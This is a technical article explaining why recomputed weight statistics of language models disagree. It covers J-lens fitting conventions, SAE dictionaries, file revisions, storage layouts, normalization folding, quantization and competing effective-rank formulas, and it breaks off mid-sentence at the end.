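# Reproducing published weight statistics from released model files: why results disagree and how to audit them

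## Weight statistics and what it means to reproduce one

A weight statistic is a number computed from the trained parameters of a neural network, or from a matrix fitted to the network afterwards. Examples are the length of a matrix's rows, the angle between two directions inside a model, and the number of directions that a layer substantially uses. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work inside, publish many of these statistics. Two people can compute a statistic of the same name from the same public file of weights or fitted matrices and get different numbers, often without either making an arithmetic mistake. This happens even though these should be among the easiest results in the field to check, since anyone with enough memory can load the file and repeat the calculation.

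Mistakes can be hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a page by jeeva2812 that accompanies files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes four wrong attempts to compute one kind of fitted matrix. All four ran without crashing and returned plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a matrix someone else had published revealed the errors. One attempt read the vector entering a layer, where the published version uses the vector leaving it. This produced the neighbouring layer's matrix, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles), close enough for the difference to look like noise. The corrected code reached 0.9984.

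### The matrices inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its number of coordinates the hidden width, *d*. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers and *d* = 4,096.

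Most of what the model has learned is stored in matrices that read from this vector or write to it. The attention part of a layer has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), uses two or three larger matrices to widen the vector and bring it back to width *d*, with a simple nonlinear function applied in between. An embedding matrix supplies each token's starting vector, and an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the last vector into one score per vocabulary token. "The effective rank of layer 12" is therefore ambiguous, because layer 12 contains six or seven matrices.

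### Singular values, eigenvalues and two norms

A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and most weight statistics summarize this stretching. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

*W* maps a unit vector along (1, 1) to a vector of length √45 ≈ 6.71, the longest it can produce from a unit vector. It maps a unit vector along (1, −1) to one of length √5 ≈ 2.24, the shortest. These stretching factors are the singular values of *W*. Their squares, 45 and 5, are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. In work on weight spectra, "the eigenvalues" normally means these squares, and "spectrum" means the whole list. Newcomers can easily confuse them with the eigenvalues of *W* itself, here 3 and 5, which a numerical library will compute without any warning.

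Two norms measure the overall size of a matrix. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 6.71. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, √(9 + 16 + 25) ≈ 7.07, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The two norms are close on this small matrix, but on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix the Frobenius norm can be up to 64 times the spectral norm, so "the norm of the matrix" is ambiguous. "Effective rank" is even more ambiguous, because it can refer to any single number that measures how many directions a matrix substantially uses. For this *W*, the participation ratio is 1.22 and the stable rank is 1.11.

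### Two kinds of fitted matrix

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, the vectors that arise inside the model as it processes text. It rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where *b* is a constant offset and nearly all the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalizes the use of many coefficients. The dictionary usually has far more vectors than the model has coordinates. Once it is in a released file, others can compute the lengths of the $d_i$, the cosine similarities among them, or the spectrum of the dictionary as a matrix.

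The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is more recent. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their aim was to find out which words an activation in the middle of a model disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. Suppose someone nudges the vector at layer ℓ and position *t* very slightly. The final-layer vector moves in response, at position *t* and at every later position *t′*. For tiny nudges the response is linear, and the *d*-by-*d* table of its rates of change is a Jacobian matrix. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general habits with the use it makes of a concept in that prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

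$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right].$$

To read an activation *h*, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the model's final normalization, multiplies by $W_U$, and sorts the scores to get a ranked list of tokens. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the lens's token vectors, one direction at layer ℓ for each token in the vocabulary. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that reads a middle layer as if it were the last.

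Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public, so outsiders cannot recompute those numbers. But they released code for fitting the lens to other models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers fitted lenses for 36 open models, the largest being Llama 70B, and individuals have posted many more.

Refitting a lens can come close to recomputing the original, but retraining an SAE produces a new dictionary. A lens is a Monte Carlo average, an estimate from a random sample, as the model card *olmo-3-7b-jlens* points out, and involves no optimization. With the conventions and the source of text held fixed, more prompts bring two independent fits closer to the same matrix. An SAE is trained from a random start, so a second run can settle on a different dictionary.

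### From the file to the published number

A published weight statistic is the result of a sequence of choices: file, matrix, preprocessing, formula, normalization, sample, and aggregation over layers. A different choice at any step can make results disagree. Because so many people have fitted J-lenses in slightly different ways, there are J-lens examples for nearly every step.

Different weight files can share a model name. In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle offers one lens for Google's Gemma 4 12B and another for an "abliterated" copy, altered to refuse fewer requests, and gives the exact revision of the weights used for each. The same lens name can also refer to different matrices. Gurnee and colleagues define $J_\ell$ in their main text as a map to the final layer, but their appendix gives the second-to-last layer as the default for Sonnet 4.5. Other people's lenses also differ in this way.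 The *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* targets the final block, while jeeva2812 targets the block before it.

Preprocessing can change a statistic without changing the model's output. The last normalization step in a transformer multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and one can fold these gains into $W_U$, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does before forming token vectors. Suppose there are two coordinates with gains 1 and 3, and $J_\ell$ is the identity. The unfolded token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have cosine similarity 0. Folding turns them into (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have cosine similarity −0.8.

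Even a simple statistic like cosine similarity can be calculated in more than one way. jeeva2812 pushed the same 32 random directions through a lens for the trained Olmo model and a lens for a randomly initialized network. The results had a cosine similarity of 0.509, although an untrained network should have little in common with a trained one. They overlap because the residual stream carries every vector forward largely intact, which puts something close to an identity matrix inside every $J_\ell$. With that part subtracted, the similarity fell to 0.008. Anyone who reports "cosine similarity between lenses" has to state whether that part was subtracted.

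Two implementations of the lens differ by an exact factor because they normalize differently. The formula above averages over pairs of positions, as does *JLence*, an independent implementation. Anthropic's reference code, *jacobian-lens*, sums over target positions *t′* and averages only over source positions *t*. A prompt of *S* tokens has *S*(*S* + 1)/2 pairs with *t′* ≥ *t*, so *JLence* divides the total by *S*(*S* + 1)/2, while the reference code divides it by *S*. The matrices and all their norms therefore differ by a factor of (*S* + 1)/2, which is 64.5 for 128 tokens. At the target layer, where a change at one position affects only that position, the reference code gives exactly the identity matrix, as jeeva2812 confirmed. *JLence* gives exactly 2/(*S* + 1) times the identity, so each program passes its own test. The ranked word lists hardly change between the two, because the lens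 normalizes $J_\ell h$ before unembedding it, so checking only that the words look sensible would not reveal the difference.

The sample is the set of prompts and positions included in the average. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences for their default lens, while jeeva2812 used 25 documents. The Qwen3-8B lens leaves out the first 16 positions of each prompt, and jeeva2812 leaves out the first 4. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, nelithb found that raising only the number of omitted positions, from 0 to 32, improved the average rank of the correct next token at early layers from 8,320 to 408.

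The last step is aggregation. Averaging within each prompt and then across prompts gives every prompt equal weight, whereas pooling all positions gives longer prompts more weight. Gurnee and colleagues report 25 evenly spaced layers and relabel them from 0 to 100, so their "layer 38" is 38 percent of the way through the model, or around the twelfth layer of a 32-layer model. They note that this subsampling makes the transitions between groups of layers look sharper than they are.

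An error early in the chain affects everything after it, so it makes sense to check the links in order. Matching a single statistic does not show that every link is correct, because some errors leave that statistic unchanged. The factor of 64.5 does not change cosine similarities, the participation ratio or the stable rank, and transposing a matrix does not change its singular values. Catching these errors requires a second statistic that they do change, such as a norm for the scale and a few individual entries for the orientation.

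### Rerunning, reproducing and replicating

The terms for checking a result are not settled. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used the two words the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, documents that already had badges were left unchanged, so an older computer science paper may display the opposite word for the same achievement. Neither scheme quite fits someone who loads a published weight file into their own program, using the same data but different code.

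For weight statistics, it is more useful to classify reproductions by what stays fixed. Rerunning means executing the authors' code on the authors' file. If the result doesn't match the published number, the record of how that number was produced is at fault: a software library or default setting has changed, somebody has replaced the file, or the number came from another version of the code. If the result matches, the computation is repeatable, but so is any bug in it, such as reading the wrong layer.

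Reproduction with independent code uses the same file and stated choices but a different program. If it fails, one of the two programs has a bug or the authors left a choice unstated, and the chain shows where to look. jeeva2812 succeeded this way, getting 0.9984 on a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B whose file recorded how its maker had fitted it. Festyve, in *jspace-lenses*, also describes an independent implementation as validated, based on cosine similarities with Neuronpedia's lens for the small model Pythia-70m that ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 depending on the layer. The lower values may be sampling noise, since *olmo-3-7b-jlens* reports that shallow layers can remain unsettled even at 1,000 prompts. They may also come from a mismatched convention, since jeeva2812 got 0.96 even when reading the wrong layer. Judging whether such figures show agreement requires a tolerance, the largest difference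 that counts as agreement, set before the comparison.

Replication tests the same claim on a new file, a new fit or another model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that he replicated the core claims about the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. *JLence* is labelled a "reproduction", but it too is a replication, because it ran on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models.

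A published number may be correct even when a replication fails. A self-described beginner, nelithb, used AI-written code and found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. The model, the code and the sample size (30 sequences, later 150) all differed from the original, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of them. The code passed two strict checks. One compared its derivatives with the effects of small numerical changes, but a correct derivative taken at the wrong layer would also pass. The main test was how well each lens recovers the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues had reported that the J-lens matches the model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens through most of the network, which they consider a virtue because they built the lens to expose intermediate steps. On that test, the failed replication agrees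 with the paper. The J-lens also did worse on nelithb's other test, predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is more relevant to the lens's purpose.

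## Checking that the file holds the matrix the paper measured

Anyone recomputing a published statistic first has to find the array of numbers the authors used. A model name can cover several files, so it helps to narrow them down in order: the repository version, the base or tuned model, the training checkpoint, and finally the tensor (the array under one name in the file).

### From repository to tensor

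Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, so the owner can replace the files without changing the model's name. Git labels each saved state, or revision, with a hexadecimal code. Software that requests a model without specifying a revision gets the newest one, which may be newer than the paper. solarkyle guards against this for a Qwen3.6-27B lens by recording the underlying model's revision, 6a9e13bd6fc8. A file hash, a short code that depends on every byte of a file, is a stricter check. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash are identical for practical purposes. Files with different hashes may still hold the same tensors, because changing the format or metadata also changes the bytes. When the hashes differ, one has to compare the tensors themselves.

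Developers typically train a base model on general text and then tune a copy to follow instructions. The two models usually have the same tensor names and shapes, so code for one runs on the other. Matrices that researchers fit to each model can also look alike. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for both versions of Google's Gemma 3 models. They initialized the instruction-tuned model's SAEs from the base model's and continued training on chat data, so a dictionary vector in one file may closely resemble the vector at the same position in the other. For some layers, the release also has at least a dozen dictionaries for the residual stream alone, in four sizes and three levels of sparsity. "Gemma Scope 2, layer 31" could refer to any of these, in either the 12B or the 27B model.

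Sometimes the right model is not public. The *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices* were fitted to a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a local disk, so anyone who downloads the ordinary Qwen3-4B has a different model.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are harder still to tell apart. jeeva2812 fitted lenses to 24 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Two lenses fitted to the same checkpoint on separate sets of 25 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Lenses from checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, late in training, had a similarity of 0.9735, so a lens from the wrong late checkpoint could easily be mistaken for a noisy fit to the right one.

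The last item is the tensor's full name, which gives the layer and the part of the layer. Most software counts layers from 0, so layer 12 in code is the thirteenth layer.

### Two nearly identical Pythia models

EleutherAI trained its Pythia language models on a text collection called the Pile and saved many checkpoints during training. It trained each size twice, once on the full collection and once on a version with repeated documents removed. The two models of each size have the same architecture, and their names differ only in the ending "-deduped".

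Conjecture, an AI safety company, studied how the deduplicated models' weights change during training. After a reader asked how consistent the findings were, it repeated the analysis on the non-deduplicated models and compared the plots by eye. In the "800m" size, the singular values of the attention weights had nearly the same distribution in both models, with many values near zero and a long tail of large ones. In the "1.3b" size, the norms of the MLP matrices often changed at the same time and by the same amount, block by block. The attention weights differed more, and their norms shifted much more sharply at checkpoint 20 in the deduplicated model, for reasons Conjecture could not explain.

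Someone who loads the wrong Pythia will therefore get the right shapes, plausible norms and a spectrum that looks like the published one. Conjecture gave no figures for how close the two sets were, so its plots can't be used to set a tolerance. Comparing a few weights would tell the models apart, because the same entry will almost never have the same value in both.

The size labels can also lead to the wrong file. EleutherAI now names the models by total parameter count, so the 16-layer "800m" is now Pythia-1B and "1.3b" is Pythia-1.4B. It also retrained the whole suite and kept the first set under names ending in "-v0". Conjecture's use of the old labels suggests that it worked with the first set, but the name Pythia-1B now refers to the retrained model.

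Another reader asked whether Conjecture's "attention QKV weight matrix" meant the query, key and value matrices side by side, their sum, or something else. The spectrum depends on which of these was measured.

### Storage conventions that cause no error

Pythia and GPT-2 both store the query, key and value matrices as one fused tensor, but they arrange it differently. GPT-2 small has *d* = 768, and its fused tensor is 768 by 2,304, with the three matrices in consecutive blocks of 768 columns. Pythia-1B has *d* = 2,048 and 8 attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer. Its fused tensor has 256 rows of queries, 256 of keys and 256 of values for the first head, then the same for each later head. Cutting its 6,144 rows into equal thirds therefore gives a first "query" matrix that contains everything from two heads plus the queries and keys of a third. This matrix has the expected shape,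 2,048 by 2,048, and its spectrum looks normal.

Leaving the tensor whole also changes the result. If *M* is the three matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* side by side, as in GPT-2, then

$$MM^\top = QQ^\top + KK^\top + VV^\top .$$

The squared Frobenius norms add, but the rest of the spectrum depends on how much the three matrices' input directions overlap. Suppose each matrix has ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest zero, for a participation ratio of 10. If all three have the same ten input directions, *M* has ten eigenvalues equal to 3, and its participation ratio is still 10. If their input directions are all orthogonal, *M* has thirty eigenvalues equal to 1 and a participation ratio of 30. You therefore can't recover the three separate values from the fused one.

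Hugging Face's GPT-2 also stores its layer weights with one column per output, while most models use the usual PyTorch layout of one row per output. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so both norms, the participation ratio and the stable rank stay the same. Row lengths and cosine similarities between rows do change, because the rows are now the original columns, and the matrix's input and output directions are swapped. If the matrix isn't square, the next multiplication usually fails with an error. GPT-2 small's attention output matrix is 768 by 768, so using it in the wrong orientation doesn't cause a shape error.

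In many recent models, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key heads of 128 rows each, so its key matrix is 1,024 by 4,096 and its rank cannot exceed 1,024. Some analysis software repeats each key head four times so that every query head has its own copy. This multiplies $K^\top K$ by four, which doubles every nonzero singular value and the spectral and Frobenius norms but does not change the participation ratio or stable rank. It also gives every row three exact duplicates, which distorts any average of cosine similarities between rows.

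SAE dictionaries can differ in the lengths of their vectors. McDougall and colleagues rescale every dictionary vector to length 1 after each training update. They also divide the activations by a constant *c* during training, then adjust the SAE afterwards so that it accepts raw activations. Such an adjustment can be made by multiplying either the dictionary vectors or the coefficients by *c*, and the reconstructions are identical. Multiplying the vectors scales their norms by *c* but doesn't change the dictionary's cosine similarities, participation ratio or stable rank. If an SAE's vectors have unequal lengths, rescaling each to length 1 preserves the cosine similarities but changes the spectrum and both effective ranks. The matrix's orientation also matters, because the *Gemma Scope 2* paper writes the dictionary vectors as columns, while SAELens, a common SAE library, stores them as rows.

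LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning, leaves the original matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. The tuned model uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where *r* is the rank of the update. The weight file holds *A* and *B*, and a separate configuration file holds α. With *r* = 64 and α = 16, forgetting the factor makes the update's norms four times too large. Its own cosine similarities and effective ranks are unaffected, but every statistic of the combined matrix can change. One variant divides α by √*r*, which would make the factor 2 instead of 0.25, so the configuration has to identify the variant as well.

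Some models have tied embeddings, meaning that they use a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding. The file may contain that matrix only once. A program written for a separate $W_U$ may then fill the missing matrix with random numbers, which makes every statistic of $W_U$ wrong. An average over all the matrices in a model also depends on whether the program counts a tied matrix once or twice. Tying can vary within a model family. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B has tied embeddings and Qwen2.5-7B does not. Gemma models multiply each embedding by √*d* before the first layer. In Gemma 2 9B, where *d* = 3,584, this makes the vectors about 60 times as long as those in the file but leaves their cosine similarities unchanged.

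Gemma also stores its normalization gains as offsets from 1, so a stored value of 0.5 means a gain of 1.5, and −0.5 means a gain of 0.5. Reading the stored values as the gains makes the first too small and gives the second the wrong sign. The neighbouring weight matrices are correct as stored, but folding the misread gains into them can make their norms, spectra and cosine similarities wrong.

### Folding a gain into the next matrix

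Most current models use RMS normalization, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size before applying the learned gains. Let $\hat{x}$ be the vector after the division and *g* the list of gains. The next matrix computes

$$W(g \odot \hat{x}) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\hat{x},$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. One can therefore multiply each column of *W* by its gain, set all the gains to 1, and have a network that computes exactly the same function. With gains of 2 and 1, the small matrix from the previous section becomes

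$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; W' = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 8 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $\hat{x}$ = (1, 1), both versions output (6, 13), but folding changes the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ from 45 and 5 to 117.3 and 7.7. It lowers the participation ratio from 1.22 to 1.13 and the stable rank from 1.11 to 1.07, though it could raise them on another matrix.

The query, key and value matrices all take the same normalized vector as input, so folding changes all three. GPT-2 uses an older kind of normalization that also subtracts the vector's mean, which can be folded into the next matrix too. TransformerLens, a popular library for studying transformers, does both by default when its standard loader opens GPT-2, whereas Hugging Face's library returns the weights as stored. Two people who load GPT-2's $W_U$ from the same file with different libraries can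 therefore get matrices with different spectra.

Only gains that come before a matrix can be folded into it this way. Gemma 3 also normalizes the output of each MLP and multiplies it by a gain before adding it to the residual stream. Folding that gain into the MLP's last matrix would change the root mean square that the normalization divides by, so the network would compute a different function.

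For a reproduction, the correct spectrum is the one the paper used, whether folded or unfolded. Neither is correct in general, which is why some researchers object to drawing any conclusions from weight metrics.

### Precision and quantization

Many developers release weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that changes a number by at most one part in 256 when rounding it. Weyl's inequality limits what this can do to a spectrum. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, state it for a matrix *W* with an error *E*:

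$$|\sigma_k(W+E) - \sigma_k(W)| \le \lVert E \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } k .$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the *k*-th largest singular value, and the right-hand side is the spectral norm of the error. In a large matrix the rounding errors mostly lack a common direction, so this norm is usually well under 1 percent of the largest singular value. Rounding therefore has little effect on the largest singular values, or on the norms, the stable rank and the participation ratio, which depend mainly on them. But a singular value that should be zero can take any value up to the bound.

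Rank is the statistic that rounding is most likely to change. Suppose the product *BA* is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 64 singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero. Its entries are typically about 8/4,096, or 0.002, in size. Storing the product in bf16 typically changes each entry by about 0.16 percent, or 3 × 10⁻⁶. A matrix of random errors that size has a spectral norm of about 2 × √4,096 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0004. The stored matrix therefore has 64 singular values near 1 and 4,032 small ones, none much above 0.0004.

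NumPy computes a matrix's rank by counting the singular values above a threshold. By default, the threshold is the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times the machine precision. In 32-bit arithmetic that is about 0.0005, just above the rounding errors, and the rank comes out as 64. If someone first converts the matrix to 64-bit numbers for accuracy, the threshold drops to about 10⁻¹², which is below the rounding errors, and the rank comes out as 4,096. The participation ratio is 64 in both cases.

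Rounding also affects a fine-tuning update recovered by subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's. Near 0.02, a common size for a weight, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.00012 apart. Saving in bf16 erases any change smaller than half that spacing and rounds larger changes to a multiple of it, so statistics of the difference partly reflect the number format.

Quantized files store each weight as an 8-bit or 4-bit code, with a separate scale for each small block of weights. Software must multiply the codes by their scales to get the actual matrix. A program that reads the raw codes instead gets meaningless statistics. With 4-bit codes, the tensor it reads is also often half the expected size, because two codes fit in one byte.

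The size of quantization's effect on a spectrum is less certain. Huang and colleagues treat the error as random with a mean of zero, and conclude that small singular values have larger relative errors and that the stable rank always rises. In a GPT-2-sized model, they measured a rise from 2.52 to 2.71 under simulated NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. But they measured what they call "MLP embedding matrices", and in their theory the embedding matrix is the data entering a layer, so these numbers may not apply to weights. Their description of their plot also fits poorly with their theorem, because they report the strongest attenuation in the largest singular values, where the theorem predicts the smallest relative error.

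The proof assumes evenly spaced levels and one step size for the whole matrix, whereas NVFP4 has unevenly spaced levels and a scale for every 16 numbers. The word "always" also depends on the assumption that errors average to zero. For example, rounding the diagonal matrix with entries 7 and 0.4 to whole numbers keeps the 7 but turns the 0.4 into 0, which lowers the stable rank from 1.003 to 1. In the same paper's training runs, the 4-bit model also had the lower stable rank by step 100 (1.00 against 1.08 in bf16). One cannot correct a statistic from a quantized file by assuming that quantization raised it, so a fair comparison needs weights in the same format as those behind the published statistic.

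### Released lenses for the same model

J-lens files with the same name and matrix dimensions can be fitted to different data. Qwen3.6-27B has at least two public lenses, both named `lens.pt` and both holding 5,120 by 5,120 matrices. In *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, camilablank fitted one to 25 prompts from a sample of the Pile. The other, solarkyle's, was fitted to 100 prompts of Wikipedia text.

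camilablank's repository has a second `lens.pt` for the same model, the R-lens. It comes from the same forward pass, but changes how derivatives flow backwards through the normalization and MLP steps, in order to give cleaner readings at early layers. The file stores its matrices under the same name, `J`, as the ordinary lens does. Only the folder name and the provenance record inside the file distinguish them.

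Repositories can also share a name. The name *jacobian-lens* is used for Anthropic's code, Neuronpedia's collection of fitted lenses, and a folder of lenses for other target layers. That folder includes its fitting script, which fits the lenses in bf16 on 100 Wikipedia prompts. Neuronpedia's model card lists only the software library. Neuronpedia's fitting settings appear to be in files next to the lenses, because the plans for *olmo-3-7b-jlens* include a fit configuration to match Neuronpedia's release format.

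*Jacobian Lens Playground*, an interactive demonstration, describes "the released lenses" as using 1,000 prompts, but other public lenses use far fewer. One file in *prabodha-lenses*, a set that targets a middle band of layers, used 16. More prompts make a fitted lens less noisy, but they would not remove other differences between the releases. The *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* was fitted using 4-bit weights of Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters, and Kameshr's *jspace-lenses* use a different estimator. The table shows what the model cards state.

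| Release | Model | Prompts | Text | Target layer | Precision | Model revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| camilablank | Qwen3.6-27B | 25 | Pile sample | second to last | not stated | not stated |
| solarkyle | Qwen3.6-27B | 100 | WikiText-103 | not stated | bf16 | stated |
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens* | Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | FineWeb | last | bf16 | not stated |
| Kameshr | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1,000 | not stated | last | not stated | not stated |
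| *Inkling J-space lens* | Inkling | 250 | WikiText-103 | last | 4-bit weights, bf16 arithmetic | not stated |

The choice of estimator can matter more than anything in the table. The usual method computes a prompt's whole Jacobian *J*, one row for each of the *d* output coordinates. For Inkling, with *d* = 6,144, this took 96 backward passes of 64 rows each. Kameshr's Llama lens uses 32 random projections instead of 4,096 rows. The standard form of random projection draws a vector *v* of random signs, computes $v^\top J$, and uses $v v^\top J$ as an estimate, which equals *J* on average.

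Kameshr's card does not state whether the same 32 vectors were used for every prompt. If they were, the resulting matrix has rank at most 32. If each of the 1,000 prompts had new vectors, there were 32,000 in total, and the expected size of the random error is at least √(4,095/32,000), or about 36 percent, of the true matrix's Frobenius norm. An error of that size may leave the ranked words intact, because it is spread over thousands of directions, but it could distort an effective rank. Comparing that effective rank with one from an exact fit would partly measure the difference between the two estimators.

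Numbers published with a file may have been measured on a different file. The Qwen3-8B release includes layer-by-layer diagnostics, such as a kurtosis of 1.61 at layer 27 (kurtosis measures how strongly a few large values stand out). These diagnostics come from a 100-prompt pilot, while the uploaded lens uses 1,000 prompts. The card states this and suggests rerunning them, but someone who missed the note could spend a long time looking for a bug.

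### Quick tests before computing anything

Checking shapes takes seconds, but it can't distinguish between models with the same dimensions. Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B all have 32 layers and *d* = 4,096, so full sets of lenses for them have the same shapes. File size gives a rough check on precision. Inkling's 65 matrices of 6,144 by 6,144 take about 9.8 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers and would take half that in bf16.

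A known norm is a better test. camilablank's files include the matrix at the target layer, which should be exactly the identity. Its Frobenius norm should therefore be √*d*, or about 71.6 for Qwen3.6-27B. jeeva2812 published the norm and average diagonal entry for each layer of the Olmo lens, so anyone with the matrices can recompute both. The Inkling release includes two lenses from separate halves of the prompts, and their average should match the merged file to within about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

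The strongest test of extracted weights is to rebuild the model from them, run text through it, and compare the output scores with those of the reference model. This catches a badly split attention tensor, a missing unembedding or a misread Gemma gain, provided the rebuild includes the affected part of the network. *JLence* matched the reference scores with a difference of exactly 0.0 on four models, but that check applied only the last normalization and the unembedding to the model's own final vector, so it would miss an error in reading a middle layer's weights. Folding leaves the model's function unchanged, so even a complete rebuild would show only small rounding differences. Detecting it requires a norm or a few individual entries from the authors' version of the matrix.

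For a fitted lens, one can also nudge an activation slightly and check that the output changes as the Jacobian predicts. A correct lens can fail this check if the arithmetic is not precise enough. On Gemma 2 9B in 32-bit arithmetic, *JLence* reports errors of 0.5 percent with a step of 0.1, 7 percent with 0.01, and 33 percent with 0.001, because smaller steps meant subtracting large, nearly equal numbers. nelithb had the same problem on GPT-2 and switched to 64-bit arithmetic, where the largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

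## Different formulas called effective rank

"Effective rank" has no agreed formula. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, note that the stable rank is also called "effective rank" and "numerical rank", and other researchers use both names for different quantities. These quantities can differ by a factor of several hundred on the same matrix.

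### Six numbers from four singular values

If a matrix W has singular values σ of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW are their squares, 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22.

The stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, 22/16 = 1.38. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, 22²/(16² + 4² + 1² + 1²) = 484/274 = 1.77. The 90% dimension is the smallest number of directions whose eigenvalues make up at least 90 percent of the total. Here the largest eigenvalue makes up 73 percent and the largest two 91 percent, so the 90% dimension is 2.

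The entropy effective rank treats the spectrum as a probability distribution. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by the sum of them all, then take the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are distributed:

$$\operatorname{erank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The singular values' shares of their sum are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.213 and an effective rank of 3.36. Many papers use the squared singular values instead, which gives shares of 0.727, 0.182, 0.045 and 0.045, an entropy of 0.823 and an effective rank of 2.28.

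Numerical rank, the number of singular values above a threshold, is 4 here if the threshold is near the size of rounding errors. Some papers set the threshold much higher. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) counts singular values that are at least ε times the largest, and with ε = 0.3 this matrix would have rank 2. MATLAB's default threshold can be as little as half of NumPy's, because MATLAB uses the distance from the largest singular value to the next floating-point number.

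### Squared or unsquared

A paper can cite Roy and Vetterli for either entropy version, because their definition applies to any matrix. It gives 3.36 when applied to *W*, using the singular values of *W*, and 2.28 when applied to $W^\top W$ or a covariance matrix, using the squares of those values. Their worked example is a correlation matrix, whose singular values and eigenvalues are the same, so it doesn't show which version to use for weights.

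Both conventions appear in recent work on Muon, an alternative to the more common optimizers Adam and AdamW. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports the entropy of the unsquared singular values. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) uses the squared singular values and divides the entropy by its maximum, log *r*. On the example matrix, these formulas give 1.21 and 0.59, respectively. Both papers find higher entropy in attention weights trained with Muon, but their numbers are not comparable.

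*The Order Is The Message* (2026) defines `effective_rank` as $(\sum\sigma)^2/\sum\sigma^2$, the participation ratio with unsquared singular values, which gives 64/22 = 2.91.

Most of these formulas belong to one family. In a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, derives three of them from the Rényi entropies, which generalize Shannon's. With $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, the family is

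$$N_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

A higher *q* gives the large eigenvalues more weight. Letting *q* go to infinity gives the stable rank, *q* = 2 gives the participation ratio, and letting *q* go to 1 gives the entropy rank on squares. The formula in *The Order Is The Message* turns out to be *q* = ½, and *q* = 0 counts the nonzero eigenvalues. Since $N_q$ never increases with *q*, these numbers always come in the same order. The entropy rank on singular values also has a fixed place in it, between *q* = ½ and the ordinary rank:

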